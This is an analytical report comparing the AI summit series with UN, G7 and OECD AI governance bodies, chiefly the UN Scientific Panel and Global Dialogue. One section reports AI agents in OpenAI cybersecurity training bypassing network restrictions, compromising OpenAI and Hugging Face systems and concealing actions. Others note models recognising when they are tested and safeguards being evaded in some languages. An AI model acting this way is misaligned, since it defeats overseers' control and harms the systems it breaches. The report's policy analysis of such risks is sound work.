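# The UN, the G7 Hiroshima process and the OECD as alternatives to the AI summits

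## The AI summits and the forums beside them

At the AI summits, governments discuss artificial intelligence with one another and with the companies that build it. The British government held the first one at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United Nations, the Group of Seven (G7) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) have their own AI bodies and rules, some of them older than the summits. Much of the work overlaps, since the summits and these organisations both commission scientific assessments, bring governments together and ask companies for voluntary promises. Whether these organisations complement the summits, move faster than they do, or do neither depends a good deal on who belongs to each and what its members can decide.

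### How the summits work

The AI summit series has no charter, fixed membership or permanent secretariat. A government offers to host, picks the theme, invites whom it likes and steers the drafting of a closing text that is not legally binding.

A host can therefore change a summit's focus considerably. Britain's AI Safety Summit concentrated on the risks of the most advanced models. The AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain co-hosted in May 2024, added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. France's AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025, gave much more attention to investment and public-interest uses. India's AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on development. Switzerland will host the fifth meeting in Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

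Three products of these meetings have counterparts at the UN, the G7 or the OECD. The first is the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment commissioned by governments at Bletchley and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, in which AI companies promised in 2024 to publish how they would handle severe risks from their models. The third is the leaders' declarations, which governments may decline to sign. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley, but the United States and Britain declined to sign in Paris.

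### The UN, the G7 and the OECD

| Forum | Who belongs | Legal character | When it took up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | No founding text; declarations do not bind | 2023 |
| United Nations | 193 member states | Treaty organisation; General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind states | UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics in 2021; first General Assembly resolution on AI in March 2024 |
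| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States; the EU also takes part | Informal club with a rotating presidency and no secretariat | Leaders' statement in 2018; Hiroshima process from 2023 |
| OECD | About 40 states, mostly rich democracies | Treaty organisation with permanent staff in Paris; its recommendations do not bind in law | AI Principles in 2019 |

None of the four forums (the AI summits, the UN, the G7 and the OECD) can currently compel a government or a company to do anything about AI, but they differ in reach and speed. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, concede that the OECD, the G7 and regional bodies can move faster on technical standards. They argue that only the UN brings all the states that regulate AI together with the companies that build it and the groups it affects. Because both advocate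 UN leadership, their concession about speed is somewhat more credible.

At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Most of what the UN set up on AI between those years came out of one expert group and its report.

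### The UN advisory body and its count of countries

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, in a plan for digital cooperation. He convened it as the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, and gave it twelve months. The United Nations chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations. James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, co-chaired it. Members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. The body published its conclusions in September 2024 in *Governing AI for Humanity*, which rests on a majority consensus, so individual members may not agree with every point. To prepare the report, the body held 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts, received over 250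 written submissions, and collected around 350 expert responses to a survey on risks.

The members found many principles and declarations but also found a "global governance deficit", which they traced to gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

In a count of participation in seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, seven of the 193 UN member states had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The initiatives were the OECD AI Principles, the G20 AI principles, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement of 2023, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Declaration. Of the 118 states that had joined none, 48 are in the UN's African group, 44 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. All 29 states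 in the Western group had joined at least one.

The figure of 118 countries that endorsed none of the seven initiatives is more reliable than the figure of seven that endorsed them all. Only G7 members can endorse a G7 ministers' statement, so the choice of initiatives ensured that no other country could endorse all seven, and the seven that did are exactly the G7. By contrast, a country needed only one endorsement to stay out of the 118, and it could have endorsed the G20 principles, the OECD principles or either of two summit texts. The 118 figure therefore also counts against the summits, which produced two of the seven initiatives. But it dates from the middle of 2024, before the Paris and New Delhi meetings, and was out of date when Camelli and de Mooij wrote in January 2026 that 118 countries "remain excluded".

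Coordination is lacking within the UN as well as between the clubs outside it. The UN advisory body used an internal UN survey to list 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI. Of these, 23 are binding, though states wrote the instruments for other purposes such as human rights, trade or aviation. The body listed another 29 documents that deal with AI specifically, none of which is binding.

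The members used "implementation" to mean both accountability for promises and the means to act on them. None of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. Existing UN money did little to address the problem. The digital stream of the Joint SDG Fund, which pays for work on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, had financed only one project, for $250,000.

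They proposed a modest remedy. Their diagram showed the UN as an "enabling connector" among existing efforts, including the AI summits, the G7 and the OECD, and they wrote that the UN should judge where to lead and where to "step aside". On paper, at least, the UN's AI bodies began as a complement to the summits. But the members doubted that the clubs could grow into global forums by themselves. The OECD principles and the G7's Hiroshima process both accept outside supporters, but the members thought this openness might not bring legitimacy as quickly as AI was spreading.

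### What became of the seven recommendations

Two of the advisory body's seven recommendations led to UN bodies. The first was for an international scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on AI for development, and ad hoc papers on new risks. The second was for a policy dialogue open to all states, held twice a year, with one meeting focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks. Member states agreed to both but made the dialogue annual. The Scientific Panel now has 40 members and presented its first report at the opening session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

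The advisory body proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat that would report to the Secretary-General and act as "glue" between the other pieces. It took a broader form on 1 January 2025, when the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates digital policy, including AI, across the UN system. Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN allocated no new regular budget resources to the Global Dialogue, which depends on voluntary contributions and support from existing organisations.

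A capacity development network, meant to link training centres and give researchers in poorer countries access to computing power and data, is taking shape as the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Guterres said in New Delhi in February 2026 that member states had responded to his call to form it, according to South Asian Herald (2026). By July more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres, as reported in Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. Nominating a centre takes a government little effort, so the network should be judged by whether the centres share hardware and staff.

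The global fund for AI has moved more slowly than the other proposals that the UN took up. The UN advisory body estimated that giving countries a minimum of computing power, data and skills would cost $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions. Member states asked the Secretary-General for financing options, which he delivered in July 2025 in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). It gives some idea of how far countries have to go, with 59 per cent of member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries lacking a national AI strategy in 2024. The United Nations' progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, marks this milestone as completed, but the milestone required only the submission of a report.

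At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, which he said was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). His choice of venue suggests that he saw the summits as a useful place to look for donors. In July he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon. Member states have agreed on experts and meetings far more easily than on funding.

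Other organisations are carrying out parts of the remaining two proposals. The AI standards exchange was meant to keep a register of definitions and standards, debate them and find the gaps. It was needed because the main international standards bodies had published 3 AI standards by 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, without agreeing on the meanings of words such as "fairness" and "safety". The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has since opened a database of AI standards with its partner organisations. This database serves as the register but covers much less of the debate.

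The global AI data framework was to set common principles for where training data comes from and who may use it, with model contracts and data trusts to follow. Its closest equivalent is a working group on data governance under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The group covers data in general and has no special mandate for AI training data.

### Why the advisory body did not propose an agency

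Under its terms of reference, the advisory body had to consider a new international agency for AI. Some of the organisations it consulted wanted one, or at least an entity with "muscle and teeth". The body's members declined to recommend a new agency for the time being.

Their reasoning was partly legal, because an agency that monitors, verifies and enforces needs obligations to enforce, and states had signed no treaty that created them. It was also political. The UN advisory body reported little interest among member states in "an expensive new organization", and it wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year.

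The members also thought the favourite analogy, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was weak. The IAEA rests on a bargain in which states receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and accept safeguards against weapons. Nuclear work involves specific materials and well-defined processes, and states control much of the infrastructure. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, but the members expected AI weapons to be neither. They also pointed out that the most powerful AI capabilities are spread across companies as well as states. Civil aviation was not a much better fit, because regulators can separate airliners from military aircraft far more easily than they can separate civilian from military uses of a general-purpose model. The members thought better of the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body that the G7 founded in 1989. It is not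 based on a treaty and works through peer review and the damage to reputation that follows a bad result.

The legal and political reasons against an agency reflect opinion in 2024. They can lapse, and they don't settle whether an agency would work. The members recognised this and named developments that might justify a stronger institution: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". They also conceded that a response may come too late if it waits for the threat to emerge. They proposed that experts monitor for these developments, perhaps through the scientific panel, and that member states decide whether to start any formal process. This is the least developed part of the report. A threshold does little if no one is responsible for announcing that it has been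 crossed, and the states that would have to act are the same ones that showed no interest in an agency.

Guterres has since gone further than his advisers did. On 23 November 2026, he urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risks that includes independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He was speaking in Bridgetown at a special summit on AI safety, which he co-hosted with Barbados and which is not part of the AI summit series. Such a framework could still fall well short of an agency. It will also need a new champion, since Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026).

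### The Global Digital Compact

The Global Digital Compact, a text on digital policy that covers much more than AI, turned two of the advisory body's ideas into commitments. The General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad declaration on UN reform. In the Compact, member states decided to establish the Scientific Panel and start the Global Dialogue, and they asked for the financing options that later informed the discussion of a global fund. Like other Assembly resolutions of its kind, the Compact is a political commitment without legal force.

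The advisory body had released its final report only three days earlier, on 19 September, according to the date on the UN's press release, *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Three days is too short to negotiate a text among 193 states, so both ideas must already have been in the draft. The advisory body probably influenced it through its interim report of December 2023 and its briefings to governments.

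States had agreed in principle but left open details such as who would sit on the panel and what the dialogue could produce. They did settle that both bodies would be confined to the non-military domain, which excludes autonomous weapons and other military AI. This limit appears in a July 2025 draft of the rules, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025). The General Assembly adopted the final terms as resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, eleven months after the Compact, following several months of negotiations in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

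## The UN scientific panel and the summits' safety report

The International AI Safety Report had a 21-month head start on the Scientific Panel. It had appeared in an interim version and two full editions before the Panel's members first met in March 2026. The report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. A second assessment that shares a chair with the first needs some justification, which has to come from how the UN chose the experts and what they can write about.

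### How governments designed the Panel

The UN advisory body had proposed a scientific panel and the Global Digital Compact had promised one, but diplomats still had to settle who would control it. In November 2024 the General Assembly's president asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead the talks, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the main dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose administrative link to the Panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which a government might influence the science. There was wide agreement that technology companies should have no influence.

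The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. Diplomats did not adopt this and made smaller changes. A United Nations draft from June 2025 provided for "scientific assessments", and the draft of 24 June provided for "evidence-based" ones from a panel with "balanced geographic representation". The General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote, according to United Nations records.

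Under the United Nations resolution, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints to the Panel for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep disclosing them. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, but it does require donations to the Panel to be public. Members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs answer questions in the Assembly up to twice a year, but governments do not approve what the Panel writes.

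The Panel produces an annual summary report and thematic briefs on subjects its members choose. Both must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so members can lay out evidence and options but cannot tell governments what to do. They already came close to prescribing policy in their first report, where they wrote that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, which most readers would take as advice.

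### The members and the vote

There were more than 2,600 candidates for the panel's 40 seats. Guterres said that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed them independently, according to Inquirer Plus. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington.

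This time the Assembly voted, reportedly by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members and said that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. UN offices screened the candidates and gave the Assembly a finished list, so the complaint about transparency has some substance. The complaint about authority is weaker, because the Panel has none and its members may not even make recommendations.

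### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its first report on 1 July, calling it "preliminary". Its members wrote the report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. It covers seven domains, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. The Panel's central warning, according to its *Preliminary Report* web page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

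Much of the argument concerns what the members call an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time it is solid, it may be too late to act on it. Limited access is part of the problem, because developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some models can also recognise when someone is testing them, which makes good results harder to trust.

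In 2025 the United States held 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15 per cent and the rest of the world 10 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of that year's notable AI models. The national shares are rough because the count omits any secret clusters, but these seem very unlikely to change the conclusion that most countries have very little computing power.

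The report's most quoted number comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the length of task an agent can complete alone, usually with a 50% chance of success. The members wrote that this length has been doubling every four to seven months. The range reflects a change of pace more than a margin of error, because their chart gives a doubling time of 6.6 months for the longer trend and 4.6 months since October 2024, or growth of about 3.5 times and six times a year. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) described it as a doubling of AI's "task complexity", which omits that the measurement covers only certain software tasks. The members expected agents to take on work that takes programmers days or weeks, and by December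 2026 the best models often finished tasks of a day or more.

The members were much less sure about economics. They cited American data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, and Danish data with effects near zero. They could not say whether gains on single tasks will produce growth across an economy. They also could not say how far AI raises the risk that someone creates a pandemic, and they found little evidence on whether existing AI governance works.

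Three months is a short time for a report of this breadth, and the executive summary shows signs of haste. The members wrote in it that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the body of the report, the figure is roughly 60 per cent, for the United States only, with 1940 as the base year. They also misreported a tenfold rise in the data that automated laboratories produce as a tenfold rise in the speed of materials discovery. These errors do not affect the main findings, but many officials will read only the summary.

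### Two thematic briefs

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel published its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September, less than three months after the activity ended. Its members could draw on disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR. They released the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

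The members use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for it: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had come together in a real system. The members did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. They argued that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. The remedies they presented as options come from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, which rely on incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection.

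This position is more careful than the press release, whose claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" is a lot to conclude from one incident and mostly experimental research.

The Panel's second brief followed on 20 November and covered what countries need to benefit from AI. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the members found that developing frontier models is only one of several ways to do this. Task-specific systems have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. AI systems perform much worse in many under-represented languages, and users can get round safety protections more easily in some of them, so the members pointed to test sets developed with native speakers. They also gave examples of shared computing and national training programmes.

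Neither subject was on the list of possible briefs that the members had published in July, which included the environment and child safety, so the members can evidently change course when events require it. But thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke points out.

### How the safety report compares

Thirty countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). About 100 experts contributed to the report and had full discretion over its content. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues wrote the next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with a secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

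| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution 79/325 | Governments at the Bletchley summit |
| Authors | 40 members whom the Assembly appoints | A chair and about 100 contributing experts |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of advanced AI |
| Support | UN staff, with money from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute |
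| Main output | Preliminary report in July 2026; briefs in September and November 2026 | Interim report in May 2024; full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |

The summits were clearly faster at the start. Bengio's team had an interim version of its report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), ready six months after the Bletchley summit. The Panel needed ten months from its founding resolution, and 21 from the Global Digital Compact. The difference has mostly gone since then. Both groups now work to a roughly annual cycle and can publish in between, as Bengio's team did with two short updates in late 2025.

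Both bodies work faster than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessments take six to seven years. Governments help to set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. That process would be far too slow for AI. If the length of tasks that AI agents can do kept doubling every seven months, it would increase roughly a thousandfold in six years. But a government that has approved a summary will find it harder to dismiss the findings later, a benefit that neither AI report can offer.

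The two reports agree closely on the risks of advanced AI, partly because the Panel relied on the safety report. It cited the 2026 edition for the evidence dilemma, for the point that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and for the judgement that existing governance instruments are fragmented and insufficient. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

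### Doubts about the Panel's independence

Oweke complains that governments could not agree on detailed working principles, so they passed a vague resolution that does not specify who writes the Panel's rules of procedure. At the IPCC, by contrast, a plenary of member states decides on conflicts of interest, the preparation of reports and the role of experts. He also counts four members of the Panel whose main job is at a large American technology company, and doubts that the UN can shield the Panel from the industry.

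Both objections have partial answers. Members are legally UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government "or other source", which would include an employer. The preliminary report needed only broad consensus, so four people could not easily have blocked a finding. Companies build nine in ten notable models, so a panel without anyone from industry would know less about those models. Still, a promise is a poor substitute for a published rule on when a member must stay out of a discussion.

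Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point to the same gap in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, where they ask how the Panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. By September the Panel had replied more fully that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. The staff who help with drafting answer to the members on content. These rules protect against pressure from the UN better than against pressure from companies, and outsiders have to take most of them on trust. Publishing the members' conflict-of-interest disclosures would do more to demonstrate the Panel's independence than another statement of principle.

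The UN has sometimes weakened its own case by overstating the Panel's work. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's digital envoy, coordinates the Panel's secretariat, and in a United Nations press release he called the realities in the report "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The Panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and its members did not verify the results themselves. They also listed several questions that remain open.

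### Who is responsible for an AI system

Eryk Salvaggio objects to the Panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". The OECD dropped that phrase in 2023, and Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the Panel has gone further by leaving out both objectives and design. He fears that policies built on this definition will overlook the people who make the systems, and he sees in it the influence of Bengio's concern with existential risk.

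Salvaggio is right about the wording, though he probably overstates its effect. A definition does not determine who is liable for harm, and elsewhere the members wrote that many decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". He himself quotes their statement that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm. Still, the members could have used a better definition without giving anything up.

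The September brief renewed the argument. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) contend that the panel members treated a company's poor security and oversight as a mystery inside the model. They object to language such as the remark that agents "willingly took the risk" of receiving no reward, and they want more attention to legal liability. The members had in fact attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment, and had discussed liability, including the difficulty of proving causation. The press release called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson. But the critics have a point that the brief emphasises the agents. An agent that conceals its actions is harder to supervise whether or not it has anything like a motive, so the members could have made their case in plainer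 words.

### Two reports with one chair

Balaraman Ravindran, the Indian member of the Panel, also contributed to the 2025 safety report, so the overlap in personnel goes beyond Bengio. If the people who worked on both have a blind spot, it could easily appear in both. However, the Panel has 38 members besides its co-chairs, and most of its subjects are outside the safety report's remit.

The two bodies have reinforced each other in one case. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, eight days after his UN term began, Bengio named autonomous agents with access to credentials and the internet as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Seven months later the Panel used a real incident to raise the same concern with the full UN membership. Governments that took no part in the safety report may well have had their first say in a scientific assessment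 of AI through the Panel. The Panel also goes well beyond the safety report in its work on languages, farming and national capacity.

On frontier risks, however, the second assessment mostly repeats the first, and the timing of the next reports could make this worse. The Panel's next annual report is due for the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, and the Geneva summit follows in June. If the safety report again appears shortly before the summit, governments will receive two assessments of the same risks within a few weeks. The Panel's members could avoid the repetition by citing the safety report on those risks and spending their time on the subjects it leaves out. They have a reason to show that they add something, because the Assembly may use a review in its session that opens in September 2027 to decide whether to continue the Panel.

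## The UN Global Dialogue and the summits as meetings of governments

The Global Dialogue is the annual UN meeting where governments discuss AI governance with companies, researchers and civil society. The review that could end the Scientific Panel could also end the Dialogue. In resolution 79/325, governments allowed the Panel's experts to publish findings without government approval, but they set up the Dialogue as a two-day discussion with nothing for participants to adopt.

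### What the resolution provides for

In the resolution, United Nations member states described the Dialogue as a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing good practice. They listed seven subjects, including safe AI systems, gaps in national capacity, human rights, open-source software and the compatibility of different countries' rules. The Dialogue meets alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. For each meeting, the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

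Governments neither negotiate nor sign this summary, so it does not commit them to anything. But the co-chairs can record a disagreement that the drafters of a summit declaration would have to obscure.

A United Nations draft from June 2025 provided for consultations on a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, to be adopted before the Assembly reviewed the Global Digital Compact. Negotiators removed this provision in the draft of 17 July, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Under the final text, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" and pass the result to the review. Common understandings carry less weight than a resolution, but this is the only point in the mandate where governments have to agree on any wording.

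It is less clear how long the Dialogue will last. Tanner and colleagues report a view among policy experts that it has a mandate to meet only once more, in 2027. The clause, however, says that the Dialogue will be held "annually" and sets no end date, though it names venues only for 2026 and 2027. It adds that the Assembly "may" decide during the review whether both bodies continue. The Dialogue therefore does not expire automatically, but a meeting without a venue or a regular budget will probably need a new decision to continue.

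### Two days in Geneva

Estonia's and El Salvador's ambassadors to the UN, Rein Tammsaar and Egriselda López, co-chaired the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. Consultations had begun in January and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to IT-Online (2026), while most other groups put safety first. The submissions were voluntary, so they may not represent world opinion. The split is plausible, though, because most member states have very little computing power of their own. Indonesia's communications minister described her country's principle as "capacity before compliance", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

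The co-chairs arranged the seven subjects under four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* web page. At the close, however, Tammsaar cited nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 registered participants. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, and Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 from over 100 countries. The counts may differ partly because some people who registered did not attend.

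The plenary sessions had so many speakers that they left little room for conversation. In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the legal scholars Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns remark that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues". Ministers had three minutes each and heads of government five, after which the microphone switched off automatically, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Both the American delegate and the speaker for the main bloc of developing countries stopped mid-sentence. Most ministers used their time to describe national strategies.

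Afterwards the co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which appear in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes sustained investment.
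- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

Few governments would object to any of this. The list has no separate item for the safety of advanced systems, although it was one of the four themes and most groups outside government made it their first priority. The convergence is therefore closer to the governments' ranking than to anyone else's.

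### What the main powers said

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science and technology office. She spoke about adoption and economic growth, and argued that voluntary cooperation between government and industry is the only approach to AI security that can adapt fast enough. She hoped that spreading American AI, from chips to applications, would lead to "bilateral diplomacy". She did not repeat the harder line of her superior, Michael Kratsios, who had told a UN debate in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control by international bodies (Axios, 2025).

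China's industry minister called the UN the primary channel for global AI governance. He proposed equal rights for all countries to develop AI, more open-source cooperation and joint work on standards. The Chinese ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). The US government also appeals to sovereignty but makes almost the opposite offer. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a country gains "real AI sovereignty" by rejecting global governance and adopting American technology. Both governments are in effect telling smaller countries that they can become independent by buying or downloading their products.

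The EU asked for a credible scientific baseline, free of outside pressure, to prevent a race to the bottom in which developers pursue advances "at any cost". Its representative, Roberto Viola, also said the European approach is based on international human rights law, according to EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

The Group of 77 (2026), the bloc of developing countries, spoke jointly with China and called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It wanted capacity-building to become a permanent, voluntarily funded part of international cooperation, and the Dialogue to lead to practical partnerships.

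Governments disagree most concretely about money. The Group of 77 asked for finance and technology transfer, and the American delegate offered exports. Governments also differ on human rights. Ayalew and colleagues found no reference to them in the statements of the Group of 77, Türkiye or Japan. Uruguay's diplomats read out the Group's statement and then mentioned human rights law in their own, which suggests that the Group left the subject out to keep its members united. A third disagreement is about who should take part. The Group of 77 wanted member states "at the centre", whereas the EU treated the involvement of companies and civil society as necessary for the Dialogue to matter.

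Some governments went further than any of the four. Luxembourg's prime minister said that states must be ready to make binding rules where voluntary principles fall short, and Bahrain's minister mentioned early work on a possible AI treaty. The co-chairs' four points included neither idea.

### How New Delhi compares

The India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 is the summit closest in time to the UN Global Dialogue. Its main text, the New Delhi Declaration, covers seven areas, including skills, access, trustworthy AI and energy efficiency, but contains no concrete commitments. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations backed it. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries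 and the EU. Vikaspedia gives a total of 91, so some governments probably added their names after the summit.

The United States and Britain, which had declined to sign in Paris, endorsed this text, as did China. A day earlier, Kratsios had told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). These positions are consistent if the United States objects to institutions rather than to texts. The declaration imposes no obligations on its signatories and stresses national sovereignty, so the United States gave up very little by endorsing it.

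In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, Indian and foreign AI developers also promised to improve understanding of how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and other issues, and to test models in more languages and settings, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026). These commitments are useful but much weaker than the Seoul commitments on severe risks.

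| | New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Global Dialogue, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may attend | Whoever India invited | All 193 member states |
| Countries | 86 to about 90 endorsed the declaration | 163 sent delegations |
| Text | Declaration that governments endorse | Summary that two co-chairs write |
| Promises by companies | Two voluntary commitments | None in the co-chairs' four points |
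| Head of the US delegation | Director of the White House science and technology office | Senior adviser in the same office |

The country counts are not quite comparable, because attending a meeting takes less commitment than endorsing a text. Still, the UN clearly involves more countries, and the summits are better at drawing senior people from the places where companies build advanced AI. The heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all attended the New Delhi summit.

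The UN also involves executives through a body outside the Dialogue. Four days before the Geneva meeting, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, which brings together heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, so it is unlikely to produce promises about frontier models.

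### Two calendars and one growth rate

The summits are becoming less frequent. About 6 months passed between Bletchley and Seoul, then 9 before Paris and 12 before New Delhi, and 16 will pass before the Geneva summit in June 2027. The first two Dialogues are 10 months apart.

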